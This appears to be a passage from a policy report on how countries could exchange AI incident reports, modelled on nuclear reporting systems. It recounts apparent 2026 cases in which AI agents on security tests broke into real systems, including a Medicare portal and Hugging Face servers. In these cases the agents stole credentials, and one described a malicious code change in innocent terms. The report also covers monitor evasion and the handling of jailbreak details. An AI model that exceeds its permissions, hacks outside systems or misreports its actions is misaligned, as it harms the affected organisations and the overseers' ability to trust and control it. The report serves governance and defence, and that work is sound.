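A reactor event happens at one site under one regulator, and the country where it happens files the report. The Medicare intrusion, by contrast, involved an American company's model and an Australian government agency's computers. The computation could easily have involved a third country, because OpenAI runs agents' actions in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers in the cloud that need not be in the same place as the machines running the model. In the Hugging Face case, agents took credentials from servers in four regions.

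For the Medicare intrusion, Australia could fill in two of the twelve fields from its own records: the systems affected and what the agent took. It could contribute to two more, the date and the description. The other eight depend on information held by OpenAI, which the American government is in a much better position to demand. They are the operator, the type of model, the scale of the test, the conditions beforehand, how staff detected the intrusion, the causes, the lessons and the corrective actions.

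That is a good argument for making the home state responsible for the report. But the home state may have little reason to file one. Its own citizens have not suffered, the report would embarrass an important company, and in the United States no federal law clearly requires the developer to tell officials. Australia had plenty of reason to act but no technical channel for doing so. Albanese described the incident in a United Nations speech and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed with the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

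A workable rule would let either the home state or the affected state open an entry, and require the home state to complete it. If Washington left the cause and remedy blank, every other member could see the gap and ask about it. The nuclear secretariat could similarly prompt a country under the OECD's rules, but here the affected state would start the process. The country hosting the computers would rarely know much about the model or the harm, so it might only have to make sure that the data centre kept its logs.

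Even identifying the affected state can take months. When the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, it asked, among other things, whether the summer's breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Gemini case is further complicated because Irregular was running the test. If the operator is whoever gives an agent its permissions, the first duty to report would have fallen on Irregular, whose regulator might be in a different country from Google's. An AI report form would need to list several states and let members correct the list later.

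#### What a national coordinator would have changed

The Medicare dates also show what happens when nobody knows whom to contact. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembles them from Australian and American reporting:

- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned. Staff check it once a day.
- **11 September:** Somebody reads the email.
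- **15 September:** Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency.
- **22 September:** Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details.

After OpenAI's long delay, another 12 days passed before the agency asked its first question. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

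A named coordinator in each country could have removed most of those 12 days. OpenAI would have had an address to write to, and the person reading the message would have known which agencies to call and what to ask. A coordinator might also have shortened the weeks before the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The nuclear practice of sending a brief notice first and a full report later exists for this situation. But a coordinator could not have shortened the two months before OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

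### How many reports would there be?

Countries sent the nuclear exchange 65 reports in 2024, from a world fleet of roughly 440 reactors. AI systems run far more often than that, and a single test can involve more agents than there have ever been power reactors. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for the July tests alone. Suppose there were 20,000, and 1% of them did something outside their permissions:

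20,000 × 0.01 = 200 events

One set of tests at one company would then produce about three times as many events as the nuclear exchange receives in a year. The 1% is an assumption, but even at 0.1%, there would be too many events to manage once several companies were running tests every week.

There are already enough real AI incidents that they need sorting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Nuclear plants already handle their own incidents in much the same way.

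A reporting system would first need to define what counts as one event. Filing 700 reports on the Hugging Face incident because 700 agents took part would be pointless, because the agents shared a message board and the tasks they discussed came overwhelmingly from the same unsolvable group. A sensible rule would be to file one report for each new pattern of behaviour in a given combination of model, permissions and safeguards, with a count of how often it occurred. A coordinator could then share a pattern when it first appeared and afterwards only update the count, unless the consequences got worse.

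People cannot read enough of this material to find the patterns themselves. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents and say they could not have done the work in the time available without them. But one of these agents missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials and described its change to Hugging Face's code in misleadingly innocent terms, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was malicious.

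The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. An exchange that relied on automated screening should at least use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of what the model discarded.

Cost is another reason to investigate a few incidents thoroughly rather than look at all of them briefly. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, not counting salaries. If every report needed as much, 65 a year would cost $26 million, which governments and AI companies could easily afford, but a thousand would cost $400 million. Most would cost less, because Hugging Face was an unusually complicated case, but not by enough to change that conclusion.

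Letting the developer alone choose which few incidents to investigate thoroughly would be risky, because the developer has the most to lose from such an investigation. An AI regulator with the right to see a company's log of minor events could check it for missing reports, as nuclear inspectors do.

When a report arrives, AI developers have one advantage over plant operators, because they can search records of what their systems have already done. Evidence of the Medicare intrusion was in OpenAI's records for about two months before the company looked for it, and it looked only after the Hugging Face incident. An exchange could make such searches routine. When one developer confirmed a new kind of failure, every other developer would search its old transcripts for the same failure and report the results. This would work only if the companies had kept the transcripts, and somebody would have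 to decide how many months of them to keep.

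## Confidential channels: trade secrets, dual-use information and rival states

An AI developer cannot search its old records for the kind of failure a competitor has had unless the competitor tells it what to look for. Nuclear operators have warned one another about events since 1979 through their own organisations, which keep most of the reports from the public. AI developers risk more by sharing such warnings, because a detailed report could help a competitor, an attacker or a hostile government.

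### Why nuclear operators confide in one another

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO analyses events at its members' plants and tells the other members what to change. It also inspects each plant, using teams that include staff from other companies, and rates it from 1 (the best) to 5.

Joseph Rees (1994) explained in *Hostages of Each Other* why companies put up with this. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against nuclear power, so even the best-run company could have lost its reactors because of another company's failures. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to tell the others about a bad valve and make sure they fixed it. At a yearly meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how every plant had scored, and those with poor scores had to face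 colleagues whose business they were endangering.

Embarrassment did not always make companies act. INPO spent years urging Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended partly on backing from the NRC. A confidential group of AI developers would probably need similar backing from a regulator.

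After Chernobyl, operators extended the argument to other countries. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, before the Cold War had ended, and its members review one another's plants and exchange event reports in confidence. Such candour is of limited use if no member asks about the most dangerous weakness. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when the 2011 accident happened, but WANO's reviews had concentrated on how companies ran their plants. WANO extended them to plant design and severe accidents only after the accident.

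### The court case over INPO's reports

INPO voluntarily gave the NRC its event reports on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The dispute reached the full federal appeals court in Washington as *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

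The court held, by seven votes to four, that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company supplied voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority wanted companies to keep giving the government such information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented because judges would no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

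The new rule covered only voluntary reports. If the law compelled a company to supply information, the agency generally still had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Federal officials could therefore protect a compulsory AI incident report much as they would a voluntary one. However, a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, and courts have disagreed about how this applies to business information.

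This protection applies only to public requests to American federal agencies, and every other country in an exchange has its own disclosure law. If all members could read every report, a report could be disclosed under whichever country's law protected it least. A reporting country might therefore need to choose which members can read its most sensitive reports, as the "Confidential" class of the IRS allowed.

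### Do AI developers have the same motive?

One AI developer's failure can bring its rivals new regulation, but it can also bring them new business. After the summer's intrusions, the European Commission questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the White House task force demanded disclosure from the whole industry. But the American restrictions on Claude Fable 5 applied to only one company, whose customers could switch to a competitor's model. Philadelphia Electric's customers had no such choice when Peach Bottom closed, because most American power companies at the time held regional monopolies.

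An information exchange can survive competition among its members. INPO continued after many American states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, even though some of its members then competed with each other. But sharing a lesson about valves does not help a competitor make better electricity. AI incident reports are more sensitive because they may describe how a developer trains its models, which could help competitors improve theirs.

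Companies asked METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, to leave some material out of its 2026 reports, and these requests give some idea of what the companies most want to protect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents acting on their own against the companies that use them. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims about models that act against its intentions. Anthropic could have cut any part of the review or vetoed it, but removed nothing.

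Anthropic was much more protective of information about the speed of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

These are only a few assessments, and METR may have left out details it expected a company to remove. They still suggest that developers guard their methods more closely than their failures, which is encouraging for an incident database. But methods and failures are hard to separate when the way a developer trained the model caused the failure. The scale of a test can also be sensitive, as it was for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

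Removing the company's name from a report would do little to hide who filed it. Suppose six developers share reports and one of them files anonymously. Each of the other five knows it did not write the report, so a blind guess has a one in five chance of being right. If the report mentions that the model's weights were public, or that a particular outside firm ran the test, perhaps one or two candidates remain. The exchange could remove those details too, but readers may need them to tell whether their own models are at risk.

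Nuclear operators share safety information without anonymity. IRS reports name the plant, and INPO's members knew one another's ratings. An AI exchange could likewise name the developers and restrict how readers use the reports, for example by banning companies from using a competitor's report in a sales pitch. Such a ban would be hard to enforce in private conversations with customers, so developers would still have to trust each other somewhat.

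### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers' closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined later, and the members announced their information-sharing agreement in 2025. The workshop slides published by NIST define its three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses** are flaws that somebody could exploit to compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
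- **Threats** involve attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share methods of attack and technical signs of an intrusion.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon.

All three categories mainly concern people who might attack a model or use one to attack others, so they suit accidents less well. The agent that submitted real visa applications does not clearly fit any of them. Parts of the Hugging Face incident would fit, including the weakness in OpenAI's package service and the agents' skill at hacking. The other lessons, about impossible tasks and agents that leave each other notes, would fit only if members interpreted the categories broadly.

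The Future of Life Institute describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety. It did not name xAI among the signatories and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. But outsiders would see little of a confidential channel even if its members used it every day, so the lack of published detail is not evidence that the agreement has failed, though it means outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has prevented anything.

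The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and the NIST slides advise against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. That advice is sensible because companies would share less if every message to a competitor could trigger a legal reporting deadline. But following it could leave a regulator as the only party unaware of a common fault. INPO dealt with this by giving the NRC copies of its reports, and the Forum could do the same for AI regulators.

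#### An evaluator in the middle

Rival developers can also share confidential information with the same outsider without sharing it with each other, as the four companies did with METR in early 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how preparing to share transcripts with METR unexpectedly helped the company find an incident it had missed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

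Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because it relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models, this is good but not conclusive evidence that there were no others. The fourth incident was discovered because the company had to prepare its records for someone else.

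All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside evaluation firm, which had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. A firm like this may work for several developers, much as a valve maker supplies several plants. If its contracts forbid it from discussing one customer's tests with another, it may not be able to properly warn them all about a mistake that affects them all. A confidential exchange should therefore admit evaluation firms and override such clauses for safety warnings.

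METR still depends on invitations, whereas every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

### When a report helps the attacker

Dual-use information helps defenders fix a weakness but also helps attackers exploit it. If a report gives the exact wording of a jailbreak, every developer can test its models against it the same day, but a criminal with access to the report can use it just as quickly.

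Nuclear incident reports are harder to misuse than AI incident reports. Someone who learns that a relief valve has corroded still has to get into the plant to exploit it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can try a reported jailbreak. This is probably the main reason the IRS can include countries as hostile to each other as the United States and Iran.

In the software industry, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and publishes the details only after a fix. This approach depends on a fix being released and users installing it. An AI developer may be able to block a jailbreak only partly, and it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so some details might have to stay secret for years.

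#### Can safety and security be separated?

Nuclear authorities partly separate operating experience from security information. The IAEA's guide to operating experience leaves out experience relating to nuclear security, mainly because some of it may be confidential under the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material. The IAEA accepts that many of the guide's recommendations would also be relevant to security. States report thefts, losses and smuggling of nuclear material through another IAEA system, the Incident and Trafficking Database, which dates from 1995.

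Even the nuclear industry does not separate safety information from security information by type of event. The guide's definition of an event includes deliberate acts by other people and unauthorised acts, as long as their possible effects on safety are not negligible. If an intruder damaged a pump, operators of other plants could learn how the reactor behaved without the pump, but they would not need to know how the intruder got past the guards.

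AI incidents are harder to divide into safety and security cases. In the Hugging Face attack, no human attacker told the agents to break in, so it began as an accident, but its victim experienced an intrusion. Sending the whole report to a security database would keep the lesson about impossible tasks from people who design tests, while sending it to a safety database would spread details of the weaknesses the agents exploited.

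It makes more sense to divide the information inside each report. The following table suggests how this might work.

| Information | Who needs it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A test contained impossible tasks, and agents would not give up | Everyone who designs tests | Very little |
| Agents escaped through a flaw in a commercial product | The manufacturer immediately, then its customers | The method, until customers can install a repair |
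| A particular prompt gets past a model's safeguards | Developers who can test for it | The exact wording, perhaps indefinitely |
| An agent can avoid monitoring in a particular way | The developer and its evaluators; others need a general warning | The method, including from AI models |

The last row describes a problem that nuclear authorities never had. The private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains certain simple ways to disable the company's monitoring. Anthropic redacted them from the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. An exchange that used AI agents to sort its reports would have to let them read some of this material. It could run those agents on isolated computers, keep the reports out of all training data and have people handle the most sensitive annexes. This would be slower, but few reports should need such an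 annex.

When reports are divided, a reader who cannot see how agents escaped may be unable to tell whether the same route exists in their own company. The exchange could let a specialist at each developer test for the flaw without passing the method on to colleagues. That should work for a prompt or a software flaw, but it would work less well when the sensitive part is a long explanation of how a company trains or monitors its models.

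### A single place to steal from

A database that collects weaknesses from several companies lets a thief steal them without breaking into each company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed in 2015 that an attacker had entered the restricted part of its bug database. The attacker used the account of someone with special access, who had apparently used the same password on another website. About 185 confidential entries were exposed, including 53 on severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those, but the attacker could have exploited the other ten, and Mozilla believed the attacker had used one against Firefox users.

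The thief needed only one account, and an AI incident database as large as the IRS would have authorised users in more than thirty countries. Some of their governments would have weak computer security.

Given the proportion of flaws that are repaired, members could partly protect the database by sharing the details of a weakness only after the developer had fixed it. A thief would then obtain mostly a history of old problems. For weaknesses that nobody can fully repair, the central entry could describe the problem in general terms while the developer kept the method of exploiting it on its own computers. A coordinator abroad who needed more detail could ask for it, as IRS participants can through the secretariat. This would leave less to steal, but readers would depend on the developer to answer quickly and truthfully.

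Governments will collect sensitive reports even without an international exchange. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give authorities the chain of events, a root cause analysis and the corrective actions for a serious incident. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An exchange would therefore add to the existing risk of theft only by keeping copies in more places, and members could reduce that added risk by sharing the lessons more widely than the reports themselves.

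### Sharing with a rival state

A rival government that belongs to the exchange has its own password, so it can read the reports without stealing them. The IRS is an easy case because its reports concern civilian power plants. The harder precedents come from nuclear weapons, where the United States at times helped its adversaries protect their arsenals.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He argues that how far this cooperation went depended on the complexity of the technology and the trust between the states. A state can share a simple technology by explaining the basic idea, which reveals little else. Sharing a complex one requires long contact between specialists, because much of what they know is not in any manual, and that contact could expose secrets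 about weapons. States therefore need considerable trust before they will share complex technologies.

In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without authorisation. The idea was simple enough that Soviet engineers could design their own version without seeing an American warhead, so the exchange could work even though the two governments had little trust in each other.

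Work with Russia in the 1990s went deeper. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited one another and built relationships, and exchanges on nuclear security techniques ran from 1994 to 2005. Similar exchanges with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese espionage, so they had less time to develop.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, defends the exchanges with China in a paper for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). He disputes the common American view that China's weapons programme advanced mainly through theft, which he thinks underestimates Chinese scientists. He also argues that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear state. Hecker has first-hand knowledge of the exchanges, but also a personal stake in how people judge them. Even if he is right about their benefits,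 those benefits did not protect the exchanges from a political scandal.

Three relationships are too few to prove Ding's explanation. Russia's laboratories were desperately short of money after the Soviet collapse, for example, so American funding gave their scientists a stronger reason to cooperate than Chinese scientists had. Still, the distinction between simple and complex knowledge suggests what rivals in AI could share first.

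An American laboratory could advise a Chinese one to check its tests for impossible tasks. It would not have to reveal how it trains its models, and the Chinese laboratory could act on the advice without a visit. An alert saying only that an agent has escaped, which a proposed US–China channel might carry, would require even less trust. Explaining how to recognise an agent that disguises its actions is much harder. Specialists from both sides would probably need to compare transcripts and discuss their monitoring systems, which could help each side evade the other's.

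Some AI reports are sensitive even when they are simple. If an American developer reports that its model found a new way to break into a widely used product, Chinese readers learn that current models can do this, and they may try harder to build one that can. The same applies to American readers of Chinese reports. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, would therefore be the hardest to share with rival states, and an exchange among rivals should probably begin with failures of testing and supervision.

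### What the public would not see

The case for restricted access is that reviewers need to see some important evidence that is too dangerous to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's report for their October review. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

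Critics answer that companies also use confidentiality to hide things the public ought to know. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed of its research. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Privately, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

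The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it considered were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Competitors might have benefited from details of how Anthropic had sped up its research, but seem much less likely to have benefited from an admission that the company was unsure.

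An exchange between governments could have the same fault on a larger scale. A state might classify an incident to spare a national company embarrassment, and foreign officials who read the report could not tell their own citizens about it. The people who sued for INPO's reports had a related concern. If the public cannot see what warnings a regulator received, it cannot judge whether the regulator acted on them.

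METR and Anthropic have already used one compromise. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An incident exchange could similarly publish a short entry for every report, giving the developer, the date, the general type of failure and whether the developer had fixed it. The entry would also indicate whether the withheld details made the incident look better or worse.

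Such a statement can be hard to write, and METR found that it could not easily describe some redactions without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Readers would also have to trust whoever wrote the statement. A national coordinator whose government wanted to protect the developer would not be very convincing, so an evaluator that neither the company nor its home state can overrule should write it.

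## Comparative studies: what scholars have drawn from the nuclear case

Scholars have recommended several arrangements for AI that come from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, including independent investigators. Their comparisons are useful for designing a national reporting system, but much less useful for deciding whether governments should exchange the reports, because most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons, treaties and inspectors.

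### What the nuclear analogy usually means

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear experience to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations for AI. A paper that argued only that the comparison is misleading could be excluded for making no recommendations, so the total reflects how popular the analogy is but is a poor measure of how many scholars find it sound.

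The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** Some scholars study the years around the first atomic bomb, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.
- **International security.** Others adapt Cold War strategy. In one proposal, rival states deter each other from racing to dominance in AI by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.
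- **International institutions.** This is where the "IAEA for AI" appears, along with treaties, verification and controls on advanced chips modelled on controls on nuclear material.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** A newer group looks at regulators such as the NRC, and at risk thresholds, liability and incident reporting.

Hatz discusses incident reporting only under domestic regulation, so neither the work on institutions nor the work on domestic safety covers an international exchange like the IRS.

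The review also lists the differences that critics raise. AI has uses across the economy, and it consists largely of software, which is hard to detect and monitor. Private companies lead its development, people disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz argues that the analogy can still be useful because nuclear history provides concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about what fails, and precedents for ambitious proposals. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

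That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but copying a nuclear institution is harder to justify. Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires a closer similarity than the other uses do, and a government that built an AI version of the IRS would be attempting a direct transfer.

### Learning from incidents and punishing companies for them

The most detailed comparison of reporting systems is Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They started with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on these nine to develop seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. They then classified individual systems in seven of the industries, leaving out workplace safety and healthcare because reporting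 there is too decentralised.

The table applies their dimensions to two nuclear systems, the compulsory reports that American plants send to the NRC and the IRS.

| Dimension | Options | Reports to the NRC | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Company to regulator | Governments to an international system |
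| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Dangerous conditions as well as events | Dangerous conditions as well as events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Open to authorised users |
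| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure and regulatory action | Sharing with trusted parties |

On the fourth dimension, an AI model that can write a cyberweapon is a hazard, and releasing it to the public creates a hazardous situation. If a user obtains a weapon but something outside the model's control prevents damage, that is a near miss.

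Wei and Heim found no public information on anonymity in the IRS, so that entry in the table rests on the OECD's founding rules.

According to Wei and Heim, few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer information. Nuclear power partly avoids this conflict by leaving enforcement to national regulators and using the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) for learning. Wei and Heim add that a country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join the IRS, a condition that an AI exchange could copy.

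Earlier proposals for AI incident reporting rarely went into this much detail. Of 30 articles Wei and Heim examined, only three discussed all seven dimensions. Eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory, and 21 did not mention anonymity.

Many scholars prefer aviation as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls it the most informative comparison for incident reporting, citing Chatzipanagiotis, who recommends separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. The best-known example is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1975. It has received more than two million reports. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

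The American rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be reluctant, because they compete intensely and already withhold technical information. Unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

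### Deciding in advance what counts as an incident

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory American system based on nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

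Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid. If it then found a customer using the model for such an attack, it would have to report the attack even if the grid stayed up.

Ortega draws on nuclear practice for several parts of the proposal:

- **Near misses.** In 2024 an American plant had to report that its secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. Nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.
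- **Fast notice.** The NRC requires notice within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Ortega would give AI developers at most 24 hours, and biological laboratories have the same limit when an organism escapes.
- **Investigation and new rules.** After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began research that led to new fire rules in 1980. Ortega wants an agency that can examine a model, look for the root cause of an incident and order changes at every relevant developer.

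Harmless events can far outnumber serious injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

The national security case comes from recent research on AI safety, although Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that nuclear plants need similar safety cases. A national security case would give AI the written baseline that several nuclear reporting criteria depend on.

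Ortega admits that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since every claim creates something to report. To counter this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But somebody would have to decide what was "unacceptable" during an incident. Ortega criticises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard for the same kind of vagueness.

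The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, and it leaves open-weight models for later research. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack or most of the other intrusions of 2026, because they happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a strong argument for requiring them to.

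Ortega's reason for choosing these industries is less convincing. Ortega groups them because the worst accident in each could kill thousands of people within months, and says AI may soon be as dangerous. That justifies spending money on incident reporting, but it does not show that the same system would work for AI.

### Optimists and critics

Hatz describes the literature on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic that AI can build on proven frameworks. Critics have mostly attacked proposals for an international AI agency, so the two sides have often argued about different things. Their main disagreements are still relevant to incident reporting.

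Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere. A power plant is a fairer comparison than a bomb, but it also has only one main use. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods under international export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies could spread training across many sites.

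Even if only a few companies train AI models, thousands of hospitals and banks may see them fail. Pesticides pose a similar problem, and American farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and hospitals contribute to a network of linked reporting systems. An AI network could work the same way, but it would be much harder to run than the nuclear one. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

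A second objection is that states controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies control AI. This is a serious problem for a treaty that assumes governments own the technology, but it matters less for incident reporting, because private companies also run American reactors and are legally required to report incidents. Critics could cite the railroads that stayed out of NASA's programme, but that programme was voluntary. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the main American database of drug and medical device problems come from manufacturers that are legally required to submit them.

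However, compulsory disclosure works badly when the rules are vague. When the American road safety regulator did not make clear which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, some companies denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

Third, the critics argue that governments broadly agreed about the danger after Hiroshima, while no similar agreement exists on AI. But exchanging incident reports requires less agreement than signing a treaty. Two engineers can disagree about the chance of a meltdown and still agree that a backup pump failed. Ortega's method has a similar advantage because it compares events with the developer's own claims.

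But governments would still have to agree on which threats a developer's claims must cover, and Ortega leaves that question open. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which considers nuclear liability treaties as a model for AI, expects similar disputes over which AI incidents insurance should cover. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that even a form field as simple as an incident's "end date" could mean either the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

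The critics' point about AI's general use is the hardest to answer, because it determines how many organisations would have to report.

### How far the evidence goes

Very little of this research examines reporting between countries. Ortega uses only American systems as models. Wei and Heim classify the IRS and the IAEA's exchanges for research reactors and fuel facilities, but their advice is for the United States, and they warn that some of it may not suit other countries. Neither Ortega nor Wei and Heim examine whether a report from one country changed what a plant in another country did. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the treaty on early notification of accidents in its comparison. It concludes that governance should be both coercive and cooperative, which is too general to guide the design of a database.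 Ding's study of nuclear cooperation between rivals is more specific, but it concerns the safety and security of weapons.

Many of the national recommendations do not depend on the nuclear case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on healthcare when it recommended a common reporting framework and a board to investigate serious AI incidents. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also start from healthcare, along with transport, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. The advice is more credible because experience in several industries supports it. The nuclear case could add evidence about how governments exchange restricted reports, which is the part of it that scholars have studied least.

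None of the three main studies measures whether incident reporting reduced nuclear accidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) nevertheless states that systematic monitoring has driven safety improvements in nuclear power and other industries. It cites Wei and Heim in the same sentence, but perhaps only to support its other point, that AI lacks such a system. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

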